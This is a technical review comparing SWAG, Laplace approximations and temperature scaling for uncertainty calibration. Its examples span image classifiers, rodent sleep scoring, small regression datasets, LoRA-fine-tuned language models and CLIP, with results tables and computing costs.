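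SWAG's covariance doesn't always help. The WideResNet's SWA solution was already well calibrated on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.0087, and sampling around it raised the NLL from 0.108 to 0.112. The covariance was more useful on ImageNet, where weight averaging alone barely changed a ResNet-152's NLL, from 0.872 to 0.868, while SWAG reduced it to 0.821. For a DenseNet-161, averaging reduced the NLL from 0.909 to 0.866, and SWAG reduced it further to 0.830. The ImageNet tests did not include Laplace.

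A simpler alternative is to skip the Gaussian and average the predictions of the saved checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, this gave a better NLL than SWAG for VGG-16 (0.898) but a much worse one for PreResNet-164 (0.784), presumably because SWAG's samples lie around the SWA solution, which is better than the individual checkpoints.

The evidence on unfamiliar images was limited. Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and compared the entropy of its predictions on those classes with the entropy on the other five. The symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of entropies, where higher means better separation, was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for ordinary SGD and 1.68 for SWA. SWAG therefore avoided the loss of separation seen with SWA, but it was only slightly better than SGD.

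### Why Laplace looked better in 2021

Daxberger and colleagues judged the Laplace approximation more favourably in *Laplace Redux*, but they tested a very different version of it.

| | Maddox and colleagues | Daxberger and colleagues, default version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | All layers | Final layer |
| Curvature | KFAC | KFAC |
| Prediction | 30 sampled networks | Linearised, which is exact for a final layer |
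| Choice of width | A scale factor tuned on validation data | Prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood |

The prediction method matters most when the Gaussian covers every layer. Sampling weights from it can then make the network far less accurate, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where accuracy fell to 21.74%. Maddox and colleagues avoided this by tuning the Gaussian's scale, but a scale small enough to keep the sampled networks accurate may also remove much of the useful uncertainty. Their results are therefore weak evidence about linearised Laplace.

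Daxberger and colleagues also compared versions of Laplace and found that KFAC did better than diagonal curvature, and that covering only the last layer did better than covering all layers. Restricting Laplace to the last layer may help because it excludes millions of directions in the earlier layers' weights that the data don't constrain.

Last-layer Laplace mainly improved calibration. On WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts such as tissue slides from new hospitals, it was better calibrated than the MAP estimate and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling. It helped much less with recognising unfamiliar images, where the default version barely improved on a single ordinary network.

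### Temperature scaling as a cheap alternative

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $t$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z / t)$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by the value of $t$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled data. For logits of 6, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.991. With $t = 2$, this falls to 0.883. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

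Like temperature scaling, the two-class probit formula for a Laplace approximation divides the logit by a number, but this number, $\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$, varies between inputs because it depends on the logit variance $v$. In the one-weight example, it was 1.06 at $x = 1$, where the training data are, and 2.05 at $x = 5$. Temperature scaling uses the same divisor for both. Laplace can therefore reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs while leaving it almost unchanged on familiar ones, provided that $v$ is small on familiar inputs and larger on unfamiliar ones.

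On test images similar to the training images, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number, is hard to beat. Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with temperature-scaled SWA on eight combinations of network and dataset. SWAG had the lower NLL in seven, but temperature scaling had the lower ECE in five, including both ImageNet networks. The differences in NLL on ImageNet were small, at 0.830 against 0.836 for the DenseNet-161 and 0.821 against 0.823 for the ResNet-152. David's low-rank Laplace method also did worse than temperature scaling on ImageNet.

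SWAG had a clearer advantage when the images came from another source. Maddox and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a collection of photographs with almost the same classes:

| WideResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on STL-10 | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 77.5% | 1.005 | 0.141 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 77.5% | 0.971 | 0.137 |
| SWAG | 77.1% | 0.871 | 0.102 |

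A temperature fitted to CIFAR-10 images was much too low for STL-10. SWAG had better NLL and ECE than temperature scaling on all three networks, although an ECE of 0.102 is still poor.

Someone using SWAG on a new network would need validation data to choose the learning rate. Maddox and colleagues say an advantage of SWAG is that it needs no validation set, but their main experiments needed none because they reused the learning rates from earlier work on SWA.

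### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

The most informative recent comparison is by Sørensen and colleagues (October 2026), who trained networks to label four-second windows of rodent recordings as wake, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set contained 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice. They tested the networks on five groups of recordings that differed from the training set in several ways at once, including recordings of narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories, and rats. These test sets are more realistic than artificially blurred or noisy images.

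The two networks tested were U-Sleep, with about 0.87 million weights, and CNN-GRU, with about 1.27 million. The table gives averages over the five unfamiliar groups. Results for the single-network methods are also averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Macro F1, U-Sleep | NLL, U-Sleep | ECE, U-Sleep | Macro F1, CNN-GRU | NLL, CNN-GRU | ECE, CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 76.0 | 0.481 | 0.077 | 77.1 | 0.423 | 0.071 |
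| Temperature scaling | 76.0 | 0.460 | 0.072 | 77.1 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | 0.481 | 0.077 | 77.1 | 0.423 | 0.071 |
| SWA | 78.0 | 0.435 | 0.063 | 77.2 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| SWAG | 79.2 | 0.376 | 0.055 | 78.8 | 0.361 | 0.070 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 82.1 | 0.299 | 0.047 | 79.7 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Ten SWAG fits | 82.5 | 0.311 | 0.048 | 78.9 | 0.352 | 0.072 |

SWAG improved on the MAP estimate and SWA for each network. Most of its gain in NLL over SWA must come from the covariance, because SWAG's Gaussian is centred on the SWA weights. The improvement in ECE was negligible for CNN-GRU. The results varied a lot between training runs. For U-Sleep, the 95% intervals for the NLL were $0.481 \pm 0.149$ for the MAP estimate and $0.376 \pm 0.060$ for SWAG.

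On familiar recordings the gains were smaller and came almost entirely from weight averaging. For U-Sleep, the NLL was 0.186 for the MAP estimate, 0.141 for SWA and 0.138 for SWAG. For CNN-GRU, SWAG was slightly worse than SWA, at 0.137 against 0.135.

#### Why Laplace changed nothing

Last-layer Laplace matched the MAP estimate to every reported digit, most likely because of the prior. Sørensen and colleagues chose the weight decay that gave a single network the best macro F1, and kept the implied prior for every method. With 3.5 million training labels, this gave a prior precision of about 3,500 for CNN-GRU and 10,600 for U-Sleep, compared with 25 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example.

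A prior precision of 3,500 leaves almost no uncertainty in the logits. If the last layer's input features had a squared norm of 100, the prior variance of a logit would be $100 / 3500$, or about 0.029, and the training data could only reduce it. The probit formula would then divide the logit by less than 1.006.

Keeping the prior fixed makes sense for comparing approximations to the same posterior, but it is a poor test of last-layer Laplace as people normally use it, with a prior precision chosen after training. The researchers did tune SWAG, trying five learning rates. Retuning the Laplace approximation might have made it much better calibrated on the unfamiliar recordings. Laplace probably still couldn't have matched SWAG's gain in macro F1, because it is centred on the original weights and rarely changes the predicted class.

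#### Four uses of the uncertainty

Sørensen and colleagues also used the entropy of the predictions for four practical tasks, and the benefit varied widely between them.

The first task was to tell whole recordings from the unfamiliar groups apart from familiar ones. SWAG raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 for U-Sleep and from 0.75 to 0.83 for CNN-GRU. SWA alone reached 0.80 and 0.84, so the covariance added very little. Two older sleep-scoring systems did better, at 0.86 and 0.88, even though they gave far worse class probabilities for the unfamiliar recordings, with NLLs of 0.863 and 0.676.

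The most uncertain windows can also be sent to a human expert. Averaged over different rejection rates, SWAG reduced the error rate among the windows the network keeps from 0.054 to 0.041 for U-Sleep, but only from 0.055 to 0.052 for CNN-GRU. Ten ordinary networks reduced it to 0.027 for U-Sleep and 0.036 for CNN-GRU.

SWAG raised CNN-GRU's AUROC for detecting windows with signal artefacts from 0.54 to 0.69, but left U-Sleep's at chance level (0.51). It did not improve predictions of where two human scorers would disagree, for which the AUROC was 0.75 and 0.74 with SWAG, and 0.76 and 0.75 with the MAP estimate.

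### Film reviews, intensive care and air pollution

SWAG did less well in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), where it was a baseline on three tasks. Their method represents each weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices and learns a distribution over the entries of both. The two classification tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, using a small transformer and the SST-2 dataset, and predicting deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-III records.

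| Task and method | Accuracy or AUROC for the task | NLL | AUROC for OOD inputs | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one network | 81.2% | 0.490 | – | 9.9 million |
| Film reviews, five networks | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 | 49.6 million |
| Film reviews, SWAG | 80.8% | 0.556 | 0.613 | 208.4 million |
| Film reviews, low-rank method | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 | 1.5 million |
| Intensive care, one network | 0.922 | 0.284 | – | 22,400 |
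| Intensive care, five networks | 0.929 | 0.300 | 0.738 | 112,000 |
| Intensive care, SWAG | 0.922 | 0.359 | 0.634 | 470,000 |
| Intensive care, low-rank method | 0.895 | 0.433 | 0.802 | 13,600 |

The out-of-distribution inputs were news articles for the first task and records of newborns for the second. The score was the mutual information, which is always zero for a single network.

In both tasks SWAG had a higher NLL than a single ordinary network, the reverse of the image results. For the film reviews, Toure and Stephens trained with AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, and then switched to SGD to collect the checkpoints. The switch may have produced a worse centre, a badly sized covariance or both. Toure and Stephens don't report results for SWA alone, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

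The intensive-care NLLs are hard to interpret for another reason. About 8.4% of the patients died, and predicting that risk for every patient would give an NLL of about 0.288. SWAG, the five networks and the low-rank method all had higher NLLs, although each ranked patients by risk quite well. Something in the training probably inflated the predicted risks, and such errors are weak evidence about the quality of a weight posterior.

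The third task was forecasting air pollution in Beijing. SWAG's prediction intervals contained 97.3% of the true values, compared with 31.0% for five ordinary networks and 79.0% for the low-rank method. SWAG's coverage was high because its intervals were very wide, averaging 87 units when the typical forecasting error was about 10.5. SWAG was also worse than both other methods at recognising data from another city, with an AUROC of 0.585 against 0.730 and 0.710.

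### Very small training sets

SWAG can fail when there are few training examples. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained small regression networks on random subsets of five datasets, with 50 subsets of each size. They counted a SWAG run as failed if its loss became undefined or it saved fewer than two checkpoints.

The table shows results on synthetic data. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the predicted distribution and the observed value, and lower is better. The SWAG scores exclude the failed runs.

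| Training examples | SWAG runs that converged | CRPS, SWAG | CRPS, one network | CRPS, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 1.399 | 0.310 | 0.223 |
| 50 | 88% | 1.287 | 0.277 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.424 | 0.261 | 0.194 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.175 | 0.216 | 0.170 |

With 30 examples, even the successful SWAG runs had a score 4.5 times as high as a single network's (higher is worse). With 200 or more examples, SWAG was better than a single network and nearly as good as an ensemble. On the four real datasets, between 76% and 88% of runs converged with 30 examples. On the dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, 6% of runs still failed with 200 examples.

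Coverage close to the nominal level can hide excessive uncertainty. On the synthetic data with 30 training examples, SWAG's nominal 90% intervals contained 91.5% of test values, but SWAG was far too uncertain, with an average interval width of 7.98 compared with 0.64 for the ensemble. With 500 examples, SWAG was overconfident, as the average width had shrunk to 0.41 and coverage had fallen to 55.6%.

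The failures may come from the training setup rather than from SWAG itself. Zhan and colleagues trained the single networks with Adam but ran SWAG with SGD, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and lowering it during the run instead of keeping it constant. A smaller rate might have prevented many of the failures. However, Maddox and colleagues also had convergence problems with SGD in 2019, on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, and switched to Adam for that dataset.

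Zhan and colleagues did not test the Laplace approximation. It can't diverge in the same way, because it takes no further training steps. But with 30 examples, the prior would determine most of the approximate posterior's width, so a poorly chosen prior precision could be just as harmful.

#### How far to trust a ranking

In that work, Zhan and colleagues mainly studied the stability of rankings. They compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units at prediction time and averages the results. For each training-set size, they estimated the probability that dropout had the better CRPS when averaged over all possible training sets. On the building-energy data, this probability was 1.00 with 50 examples and 0.02 with 200, so the ranking reversed. On the concrete data, it was close to even, at 0.45 with 200 examples.

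A new experiment can also favor the method that is worse on average. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, by 0.015, but the scores varied so much between training sets that a repeat with one new training set would have favored dropout only 72% of the time.

These figures come from small regression problems and may not carry over to image classifiers with 50,000 training examples. They are still a reason to be cautious about the other comparisons here, which repeat each experiment three to five times on a single training set. These repeats show the effect of random initialisation, but not how much the result depends on the particular training examples.

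### Cost at each stage

The two methods differ more clearly in the computing resources they need than in accuracy. The figures below are for a classifier with ten million weights, ten classes and 512 features entering the last layer, with each number stored in four bytes.

| Method | Extra work after ordinary training | Storage | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 40 MB | 1 forward pass |
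| Temperature scaling | One pass over a validation set | 40 MB | 1 forward pass |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | One pass over the training set | 41 MB | 1 forward pass and a small matrix product |
| All-layer Laplace, linearised | One pass over the training set, with gradients | Several hundred MB | 1 forward pass and 10 backward passes |
| SWAG, rank 20, 30 draws | Several epochs of SGD | 880 MB | 30 forward passes |
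| Five ordinary networks | Four more training runs | 200 MB | 5 forward passes |

#### Fitting

Last-layer Laplace needs only forward passes to fit, because one of its two KFAC matrices depends only on the features and the other only on the predicted probabilities. An all-layer version also needs gradients, which take one backward pass per class for each image, or one per image if it uses a label drawn from the network's predictions.

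The time needed to fit SWAG depends on how long SGD runs. Sørensen and colleagues added about six epochs to a training run of 57, or roughly 10%. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues added ten epochs to a downloaded network. For the film reviews, Toure and Stephens doubled the number of epochs from 20 to 40, and SWAG took 27 minutes in total, compared with 65 minutes for five ordinary networks. Someone training from scratch can collect the checkpoints during the last part of normal training, so SWAG adds almost no time.

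#### Storage

With a rank of 20, SWAG stores 22 vectors, which are the mean of the weights, the mean of their squares and 20 deviations. For a network with ten million weights, these take up $22 \times 10^7 \times 4$ bytes = 880 megabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the network itself. The ratio was similar for the film reviews, where SWAG stored 21 times as many values as the network had weights. Each increase of one in the rank adds another vector. Sørensen and colleagues used a rank of 100, so their U-Sleep Gaussian would take up about 355 megabytes for a 3.5-megabyte network. Maddox and colleagues point out that these vectors don't have to be in GPU memory.

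For last-layer Laplace, the two KFAC matrices have 262,244 entries in total and take up about one megabyte. Extending KFAC to all layers of a ResNet-18 requires matrices with about 94 million entries, which take up 376 megabytes, more than eight times the size of the network. The widest layers are convolutions in which each output depends on $512 \times 9 = 4{,}608$ input values, so one such layer needs a matrix with 21 million entries.

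#### Prediction

SWAG is slow at prediction because 30 draws mean 30 forward passes for every image. In the comparison by Eschenhagen and colleagues, one SWAG fit took about 20 times as long to predict as last-layer Laplace. Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG when training time is limited but prediction time isn't, as with medical images that can be processed in parallel and don't need an immediate answer.

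Batch normalisation also requires recomputing its statistics for each draw. With 30 draws and 10% of the training data for each, this is equivalent to three forward passes over the full training set. Drawing the 30 networks once and storing them avoids repeating this computation. They take up 1.2 gigabytes, but the 880 megabytes for the Gaussian are then no longer needed.

Linearised Laplace over all the weights avoids sampling networks, but here its Jacobian would take up 400 megabytes per image, or 40 gigabytes for a batch of 100. It also needs one backward pass per class, each taking roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. With ten classes, a prediction therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as an ordinary one, which is similar to SWAG's 30 forward passes. With 1,000 classes, it would take about 2,000 times as much, while SWAG would still need only 30 passes. Computing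 Jacobian-vector products for a few weight samples avoids storing the Jacobian and makes the amount of computation independent of the number of classes.

### Default choices

Temperature scaling is the natural first method to try on an existing classifier, because it takes minutes to fit and is hard to beat on data like the training data. Any method that needs more compute should have to improve on it, preferably on data from a different source, where a single temperature works worst.

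The default in Daxberger and colleagues' library, a Laplace approximation over the last layer only with KFAC curvature, is a sensible choice. The prior precision implied by the weight decay should be checked before use. If the Laplace probabilities are nearly identical to the original network's, as in the sleep experiment, the Gaussian is too narrow to have much effect. Trying other precisions is quick because the features and the eigenvalues of the KFAC matrices can be computed once and reused.

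SWAG is worth trying when there is time to train for a few more epochs and slow prediction is acceptable. The evidence for it is strongest for image classifiers and for data that differ from the training set. Reasonable initial settings are 30 weight draws and a rank of 20, with the learning rate chosen by validation NLL. With fewer than about 200 training examples, it is worth checking that each run has converged and that the prediction intervals have a plausible width.

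Every SWAG run also produces the SWA solution, which needs only one forward pass per prediction. In a test by Maddox and colleagues with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWAG needed about three draws to match that solution's NLL and about 30 for its accuracy to stabilize. If 30 draws don't improve the validation NLL, it is better to use the SWA weights alone.

A deep ensemble is the better choice when several training runs are feasible. On the unfamiliar sleep recordings, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks had a lower NLL than a single SWAG fit for both architectures, and it needed a third as many forward passes.

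## Use on large pretrained models

Even the lightest versions of both methods can need too much memory for large language models. The output layer of these models has one row for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 features, this layer has about 205 million weights. Last-layer Laplace with KFAC would need an output-side matrix with 2.5 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the covariance of the logits for a single prediction would be just as large. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 22 vectors of a rank-20 SWAG Gaussian would take 616 gigabytes.

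Most researchers therefore apply these methods only to the small set of weights that people add when they fine-tune a model.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then $A$ is 8 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 8. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

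A Gaussian prior centred on zero is easier to justify for these weights than for a whole network. Setting $A$ or $B$ to zero gives back the pretrained model, so the prior assumes that fine-tuning will change the model only a little. The best prior precision can still depend on the relative scale of $A$ and $B$, which is arbitrary because multiplying $B$ by 3 and dividing $A$ by 3 leaves their product unchanged.

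Fine-tuning is also where better probabilities are most needed. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) argues that large pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, but that fine-tuning on a small dataset makes them overconfident.

### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights after ordinary fine-tuning. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer. The adapters have about 4.5 million weights in total. A full covariance matrix for these weights would have about 20 trillion entries, so the method uses KFAC and treats each adapter's $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers.

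KFAC alone doesn't save enough memory. For $A$, one of its two matrices is 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the pretrained matrix that LoRA avoids training. Yang and colleagues approximate the large matrix with ten directions, which take up only 40,960 numbers. To find them without ever building the full matrix, they go through the training data and repeat three steps:

1. Append the new input vector (or gradient vector, for $B$) as an extra column to the current ten.
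2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result.
3. Keep the ten largest components.

The curvature has ten directions on one side and eight on the other, so it covers at most 80 of the 32,768 directions in $A$. The rest keep the full prior variance. As with image classifiers, a Gaussian this wide calls for linearised predictions, which Yang and colleagues use.

Each prompt contains a question and its possible answers, labelled with letters, and the model predicts the next token. Only the logits for "A", "B", "C" and "D" are used, so their covariance matrix is only 4 by 4. The method averages the softmax over random draws from the Gaussian over these logits. Sampling with the full covariance consistently gave the highest accuracy and among the best negative log-likelihoods, while the Laplace bridge was often the worst. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bridge and the probit formula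 do worse because they ignore covariances between logits. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) uses full-covariance sampling for the same reason.

The table shows results on two question sets after 5,000 training steps, with the prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood. Winogrande has common-sense questions with two possible answers, and ARC-Challenge has science questions with four.

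| Method | Winogrande-small accuracy | NLL | ECE | ARC-Challenge accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 67.4% | 3.15 | 0.312 | 66.3% | 3.28 | 0.310 |
| Three fine-tuned models | 68.0% | 2.46 | 0.247 | 68.2% | 2.32 | 0.219 |
| Laplace, output-layer adapter only | 67.4% | 0.98 | 0.228 | 66.2% | 1.21 | 0.182 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3% | 0.60 | 0.021 | 65.3% | 0.88 | 0.074 |

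The improvement is large, but the starting point was very poor. Giving both Winogrande answers a probability of 0.5 would produce an NLL of 0.69, compared with 3.15 for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge made about 18 passes over the 1,119 training questions with no weight decay, so severe overconfidence is unsurprising.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and used it to choose the best checkpoint and to tune both the prior precision and a temperature-scaling baseline. On ARC-Challenge, the NLL fell from 1.64 to 0.90 with temperature scaling and to 0.86 with Laplace. Laplace had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six tasks, by 0.01 to 0.05, and a lower ECE on five. Temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, therefore gave most of the benefit. Laplace-LoRA's clearer advantage is that it can be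 tuned without validation data, which matters when there are only a thousand labelled examples.

Temperature scaling and Laplace both gave poor probabilities after a large change of subject. Yang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tested it on law questions with four possible answers. The NLL was 1.65 with temperature scaling and 1.68 with Laplace, both worse than the 1.39 that equal probabilities for all four answers would have given.

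### SWAG on adapters

Before adapters became the usual choice, *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2023) applied SWAG while fine-tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the SNLI dataset rose from 90.8% to 91.5% with SWA and to 91.6% with SWAG.

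The dataset also has labels from five people for each pair of sentences, so Talman and colleagues could compare the predicted probabilities with the spread of human answers. The cross-entropy between the two fell from 0.83 to 0.75 with SWA and 0.69 with SWAG. They take this as evidence that SWAG models human disagreement better. However, any method that softens overconfident predictions would tend to lower this score, including temperature scaling, which they did not test.

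In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG only to the adapters of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They placed the adapters on the same layers as Yang and colleagues did. They ran SWAG at a constant learning rate of half the fine-tuning maximum and averaged 15 sampled models. A rank-20 SWAG Gaussian would take up about 400 megabytes for 4.5 million adapter weights, compared with 616 gigabytes for all 7 billion weights. Llama 2 has no batch-normalisation layers, so there are no statistics to recompute for each draw.

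| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | ARC-Easy accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 77.9% | 0.68 | 0.091 | 78.3% | 0.68 | 0.083 |
| Five fine-tuned models | 78.0% | 0.68 | 0.090 | 77.5% | 0.67 | 0.066 |
| SWA | 81.2% | 1.00 | 0.149 | 82.7% | 1.06 | 0.142 |
| SWAG | 81.9% | 0.60 | 0.048 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.065 |
| Five SWAG fits | 82.8% | 0.49 | 0.047 | 83.7% | 0.53 | 0.064 |
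| Laplace-LoRA, from Yang and colleagues | 78.9% | 0.65 | 0.064 | 85.1% | 0.49 | 0.054 |

Weight averaging alone usually improved the NLL of image classifiers. Here, SWA made the models more accurate but much more overconfident, and sampling from the Gaussian corrected the overconfidence. The covariance therefore improved calibration more than it did in most of the image experiments.

Onal and colleagues copied the last row from the earlier paper, whose fine-tuned models had a different accuracy and NLL even before the Laplace approximation (84.7% and 1.26 on ARC-Easy). The table therefore can't show which Gaussian is better.

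Onal and colleagues were surprised that an ensemble of five fine-tuned models helped so little. This may be because all five share the same pretrained weights and differ only in their adapters, so their predictions vary less than those of networks trained from scratch.

### Fewer uncertain weights

Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, reduce the number of uncertain weights further. They insert a small square matrix $R$ between two larger ones:

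$$W = W_0 + P R Q$$

The columns of $P$ and the rows of $Q$ come from the largest singular components of $W_0$, the directions in which the pretrained matrix acts most strongly. Only $R$ is uncertain, so with a rank of 8, each matrix has 64 uncertain weights instead of 65,536. A Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation then needs only two $8 \times 8$ matrices, which are small enough to store in full without low-rank compression.

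In the compact version, fine-tuning also changes only $R$. A larger version trains all three matrices and then treats $P$ and $Q$ as fixed when fitting the Gaussian. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

| Method | Values used to fit the Gaussian | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | ARC-Challenge NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.6 million | 78.9% | 0.65 | 0.064 | 0.88 |
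| All three matrices trained, 10 million weights | 16,000 | 80.6% | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.88 |
| All three matrices trained, 4 million weights | 8,100 | 78.8% | 0.77 | 0.101 | 0.99 |
| Only $R$ trained, rank 64, Laplace | 1.8 million | 78.0% | 0.66 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Only $R$ trained, rank 64, SWAG | 6.4 million | 78.6% | 0.74 | 0.107 | 1.46 |

The model in the second row matches or nearly matches Laplace-LoRA's NLL and ECE with about 350 times fewer values for the Gaussian, but it also has more than twice as many trained weights as Laplace-LoRA. The version with 4 million trained weights is closer in size to Laplace-LoRA. It had a higher NLL than Laplace-LoRA on both of these tasks, though the two were equal on ARC-Easy. Shrinking the Gaussian this far seems to raise NLL modestly on some tasks.

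The choice of subspace mattered more than the form of the covariance. On RoBERTa-large, replacing the singular components with random matrices made accuracy and NLL much worse, especially at rank 8. With singular components, a SWAG covariance of rank 2 was often enough, while SWAG on ordinary adapters got worse as the rank of its covariance fell.

Dubovik and colleagues also credit Bayesian learning with better detection of unfamiliar inputs, but their results provide little evidence for this. They trained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical and used sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC of the predictive entropy was 0.74 for SWAG over $R$ and 0.84 for the same kind of model without SWAG. For ordinary adapters, it was 0.75 without SWAG and 0.48 with it, which is slightly worse than chance. Mutual information did worse than predictive entropy for both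 SWAG versions.

### What newer benchmarks found

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, ran an independent comparison on newer models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They object that the question sets used in earlier work leave little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. A pretrained Qwen3 model already answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to only 91.8%. They argue that on such data a Bayesian method is mainly a computationally intensive way to recalibrate the model.

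Temperature scaling was competitive with the newer Bayesian methods on OpenBookQA at every model size. On Winogrande, Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than a single fine-tuned model when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared with more training data. Bayesian methods also had an advantage in active learning on a new image task, except for Laplace-LoRA, which had a worse NLL than the others. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly from so few labels.

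Samplawski and colleagues describe Laplace-LoRA as inconsistent across datasets and limited by its memory use, which grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% extra memory, but they measured it during fine-tuning and fitting. Samplawski and colleagues measured it during prediction, which requires derivatives of the logits.

The benchmark is not decisive evidence against Laplace, because it reused the original implementation's settings on quite different models. It also didn't include SWAG. Two of the three most promising methods in the benchmark learn the width of a Gaussian during fine-tuning, and Samplawski's group had developed one of them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which also learns its uncertainty during training, tested models with up to 30 billion weights. Its calibration gains were largest when the test data differed from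 the training data, and post-hoc methods remained effective when the difference was small.

### Vision-language models

The models CLIP and SigLIP convert images and text into vectors in a shared space. They can classify an image without task-specific training by comparing its vector with the vector of a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The score for each class is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This score times a constant, often about 100, serves as the logit.

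Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, fit a Laplace approximation to the last linear layer of CLIP's image encoder and of its text encoder. The standard derivation assumes that each training example contributes a separate term to the loss, but CLIP's loss compares each image with all the descriptions in the batch. They get around this by treating the text vectors as fixed when computing the curvature for the image layer, and the image vectors as fixed for the text layer.

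The curvature was estimated from 327,000 of the 400 million image-text pairs in the training set and scaled up by a factor tuned on ImageNet. Damping was also used, which narrows the Gaussian.

The image vector $g$ and the text vector $h$ are then Gaussian, with means $\mu_g$ and $\mu_h$ and covariances $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_h$. The cosine similarity isn't Gaussian, because it divides by the lengths of both vectors. Baumann and colleagues approximate its mean by

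$$\frac{\mu_g^\top \mu_h}{\sqrt{\|\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_g)}\;\sqrt{\|\mu_h\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h)}}$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the variances. They derive a similar formula for the variance and get the class probabilities from the probit approximation.

Suppose the text vectors are known exactly, and an image vector has 512 coordinates, a mean of length 1 and a variance of 0.0005 in each coordinate. If the similarities to "dog" and "wolf" are 0.30 and 0.25, the original logits are 30 and 25, and "dog" gets a probability of 0.993. The formula divides both similarities by 1.12, which narrows the gap between the logits from 5 to 4.46. Each logit has a variance of about 4, so the probit formula then divides the gap by 1.60, to 2.79, and the probability falls to 0.942.

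On seven image datasets, the Laplace approximation gave a lower ECE than the original CLIP model and CLIP with a temperature fitted on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.063 for CLIP, 0.031 with temperature scaling and 0.019 with the Laplace approximation. Accuracy was about the same, and the NLL was about the same as with temperature scaling. Estimating the curvature from a different public dataset made little difference on most of the seven datasets, which is useful for models whose training data are secret. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

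### From one token to a long answer

In nearly all these tests, the answer is one label from a short list, so the model's probability for "B" can be compared directly with how often "B" is correct. A paragraph of free text has no single token whose probability can be used this way.

A language model's probabilities are for the next token, which is often uncertain for reasons unrelated to truth. A model may give similar probabilities to "The bridge opened in" and "The bridge was completed in", then give one year a probability near 1 after either. It may also give a high probability to every token of a false sentence, particularly if the mistake is common in its training text. Once it has written a wrong year, the following tokens depend on that year and may have very high probabilities.

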